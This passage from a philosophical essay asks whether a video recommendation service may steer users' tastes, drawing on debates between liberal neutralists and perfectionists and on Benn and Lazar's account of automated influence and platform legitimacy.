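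For Ana's neighbour, the argument supports a minimum standard. If the service keeps playing clips until three in the morning and he can't work the next day, it should stop playing them automatically. But watching quarrels at eight in the evening doesn't obviously harm his health, liberty or income, so generic goods give the service no reason to steer him towards documentaries.

### Is a richer culture a neutral aim?

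Ronald Dworkin looked for a neutral way to do more than this in "Can a Liberal State Support Art?", an essay in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, quotes his warning that a government should not justify its spending by assuming that "it is more worthwhile to look at Titian on the wall" than to watch football on television. Yet Dworkin defended public support for the arts. He distinguished particular works from the cultural structure, his term for the shared forms and styles that allow people to make and understand works. He thought each generation should leave this structure at least as rich in possibilities as it found it. This would be like keeping a language's vocabulary large without telling people what to say. Officials could do it without deciding which works are best, for example through tax relief on donations.

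A video service could adopt the same policy by keeping many kinds of programme in production and making them easy to find.

But somebody has to decide what makes one catalogue richer than another. Most people would probably call a catalogue of 300 programmes in twelve genres richer than one of 900 programmes in three, but this assumes that the differences between genres matter more than those within them. A devoted fan of quarrel clips might distinguish disputes about parking from disputes about noise as carefully as a music critic distinguishes two pianists. ArtsJournal's *Liberal arts* (2026) criticises American arts policy for promoting quantity, such as "more art" or wider participation, as a way to avoid such judgements, but officials who count works of art still have to decide what to count.

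Not everybody wants a richer culture, either. Miriam's elders may prefer a narrow tradition that people know deeply, and may fear that their children will leave it if the surrounding culture offers too much else. Dworkin could correctly reply that nobody has to use all the possibilities, but preferring to have many of them still expresses a view about what makes lives go well. He seems to have come close to admitting this in a later essay, where he wrote of supporting art that would not survive in the market, on the grounds that art improves the lives available in a community.

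Hume tries to repair the argument by naming a benefit that people have reason to want as citizens, whatever they think of art. He argues that supporting diverse arts makes a society more culturally literate, so people understand their neighbours and themselves better. People who never enter a gallery can benefit too, because the arts affect public spaces and how everyone communicates.

He also proposes a test of whether such a justification is sincere. The policy's supporters should be able to show that it serves the neutral aim effectively and efficiently compared with the alternatives. Suppose the managers of a service pay for films about glaciers and say that these help people understand one another. If a series about local families would do this better for half the money, and the managers still chose the glacier films, we could conclude that they just think those films are good.

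### Saying that some tastes are better

Perfectionists, who think a state may promote ways of life because they are better, would tell these managers to admit it. Joseph Raz, as quoted by Tahzib, held that the state should "encourage the good and the valuable" and discourage what is worthless or bad. Richard Arneson criticised the neutralist position in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, a 2003 essay that he called an autopsy. In an example that Patten retells, Arneson imagines that a state receives unexpected money and can subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. If opera is worthwhile, it is hard to see why the state should refuse.

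Patten replies that perfectionist policies are unfair to the people they fail to convert. If the subsidy draws some fans of musicals to the opera, the remaining fans may face higher prices and worse shows. Similarly, if the town with the television channel persuades ten of its 25 fans of quarrel shows to prefer documentaries, the other fifteen have to split the 60,000 cost of a series among themselves, and each person's share rises from 2,400 to 4,000. Even if the town is right that documentaries are better, it has made things worse for those who still prefer quarrel shows.

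Patten treats this unfairness as only one consideration and allows that a small subsidy might be justified if it saved opera from disappearing. So he and a moderate perfectionist may disagree less about particular policies than their labels suggest.

Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, defends a moderate perfectionism designed to meet such complaints. He thinks a state can rely on judgements true of "most, if not all, people", for example that friendship contributes to their lives and that addiction to hard drugs harms them. In his view, the state should support many different goods and, apart from collecting taxes, should not force anyone to take part. A hermit who gets nothing from a policy that promotes friendship may benefit from support for art or knowledge. Mang compares him to a student whose college fees pay for job-interview workshops she doesn't need,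 but also for scholarships she does.

This is a good answer to the fifteen fans if the town also provides something they value, but it gives less guidance about which tastes to promote. Knowledge probably contributes to most people's lives, but that doesn't make documentaries better than quarrel clips. Some documentaries are dull or misleading, and a tired nurse may get more out of laughing at a parking dispute for twenty minutes. Mang also considers the objection that a state that promotes prudence must rank it above spontaneity. He replies that when two goods compete, the state can promote the one that matters to more people without claiming it is better in itself. That may be reasonable for a state with limited money, but the policy would still be made for other people, with Leo as the exception.

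Jonathan Quong, whose *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) is a leading defence of neutrality, bases his objection on respect for persons. According to Kniess, Quong argues that interfering with how people form and rank their ends can imply that they aren't competent to do so themselves. Hume describes a related argument by Harry Brighouse about arts programmes meant to enliven a poor city. Brighouse would rather redistribute wealth to the residents and let them decide how to use it. A town that buys documentaries for people instead of giving them the money seems to expect them to spend it badly.

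Quong's objection is strong against a shaper that quietly steers people towards what it considers better, but weaker against one that openly tells people it thinks a film is excellent, and why. A critic who does this treats her readers as capable of judging for themselves. Perfectionists also have their own reason to prefer persuasion. Lowry quotes Kymlicka's claim that nobody's life goes better when they live by values they don't endorse. Kymlicka allows that people sometimes take up an activity for the wrong reasons and see its value later, but thinks it does them good only once they see that value.

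The objection is weakest when someone asks for help. Ana may think documentaries are better than clips of quarrels, which is a perfectionist judgement about her own life. The service can act on that judgement without agreeing with it or implying that she can't run her own life.

### May a company have a taste of its own?

These arguments are mostly about governments, and Patten says that the fairness-based reason to be neutral doesn't apply to individuals in the same way. A small publisher that favours nature writing may turn down every celebrity memoir it receives, because it taxes nobody and readers who want memoirs can buy them elsewhere. Kymlicka wants the state to be neutral so that private organisations such as churches, clubs and businesses can argue for their own ideas of a good life and compete for followers. On this view, Ana's service could announce that it favours documentaries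 and promote them as much as it liked.

That seems right for a service with many rivals. But Kymlicka's account depends on competition between groups, and a company that decides what most people see does more to set the terms of that competition than to take part in it.

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, explain why the size of a system that shapes tastes might matter. They define automated influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them to try to shape their behaviour. This includes recommender systems, search engines and online advertising. Critics usually ask whether such a system wrongs individuals. Benn and Lazar think they should also ask how it distributes power, knowledge and resources across society, and what its small effects add up to. If a change in ranking leads each of ten million people to watch one minute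 less of local news a week, none of them has much to complain about. Together, though, they watch about 167,000 fewer hours a week, and some local news programmes may close.

Benn and Lazar conclude that the real problem with automated influence is a crisis of legitimacy. No individual has a right to any particular distribution of power, so people have to settle the matter together, and a well-meaning few can't settle it for them. *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022), which Lazar wrote with Annette Zimmermann and Kate Vredenburgh, warns against relying only on ideas of legitimacy designed for states, which leave out large companies whose power no electorate authorised. In "Governing the Algorithmic City", Lazar calls this intermediary power, because such companies run the systems through which people deal with one another. One of the problems it raises, he says, is whether it could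 have a neutral justification.

Legitimacy and neutrality are different things. An arts council with proper democratic authority may strongly favour some kinds of sculpture, and a company could rank videos neutrally without anyone having authorised it to rank them. So Benn and Lazar's conclusion doesn't imply that a dominant service must be neutral, but it does suggest that its managers wouldn't be entitled to shape other people's tastes just because their own were good.

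The better reason for neutrality is that people can't easily leave. A citizen who dislikes her government's taste in art still has to pay for it through her taxes. Ana could leave her service, but she might lose touch with friends, as students feared they would if they alone gave up Instagram. A company's duty to be neutral should therefore depend on how much its users would lose by going elsewhere. A reader loses almost nothing by changing publishers, while someone who leaves the only service that her friends and favourite film-makers use may lose a great deal.

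Even a dominant company needn't be neutral in everything it does. Neutrality of treatment seems most important for things people can't get elsewhere, such as search results, the default ranking and the terms on which film-makers get paid. The company could still have a page where named editors recommend what they love.

Enforcing neutrality would be difficult, because a government that checked rankings for it could impose its own taste. It might do better to make leaving easier. Users could have the right to take their instructions and viewing history to another service, or to choose who ranks their videos, as they already can on Bluesky. If Ana could choose between fifty rankers, each could be as opinionated as a publisher. The default ranking would still need to be neutral for people who never choose one.

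A company can also owe something to people who aren't its users. In Imbue's *Episode 34*, a 2024 interview, Lazar warned that systems aligned only with their user's interest would disregard everybody else. Ana's quarrel clips show strangers losing their tempers, and many of them probably never agreed to appear. If another user wanted the service to help him enjoy their humiliation more, those strangers would have a good reason to object, even though he wants his tastes shaped that way.
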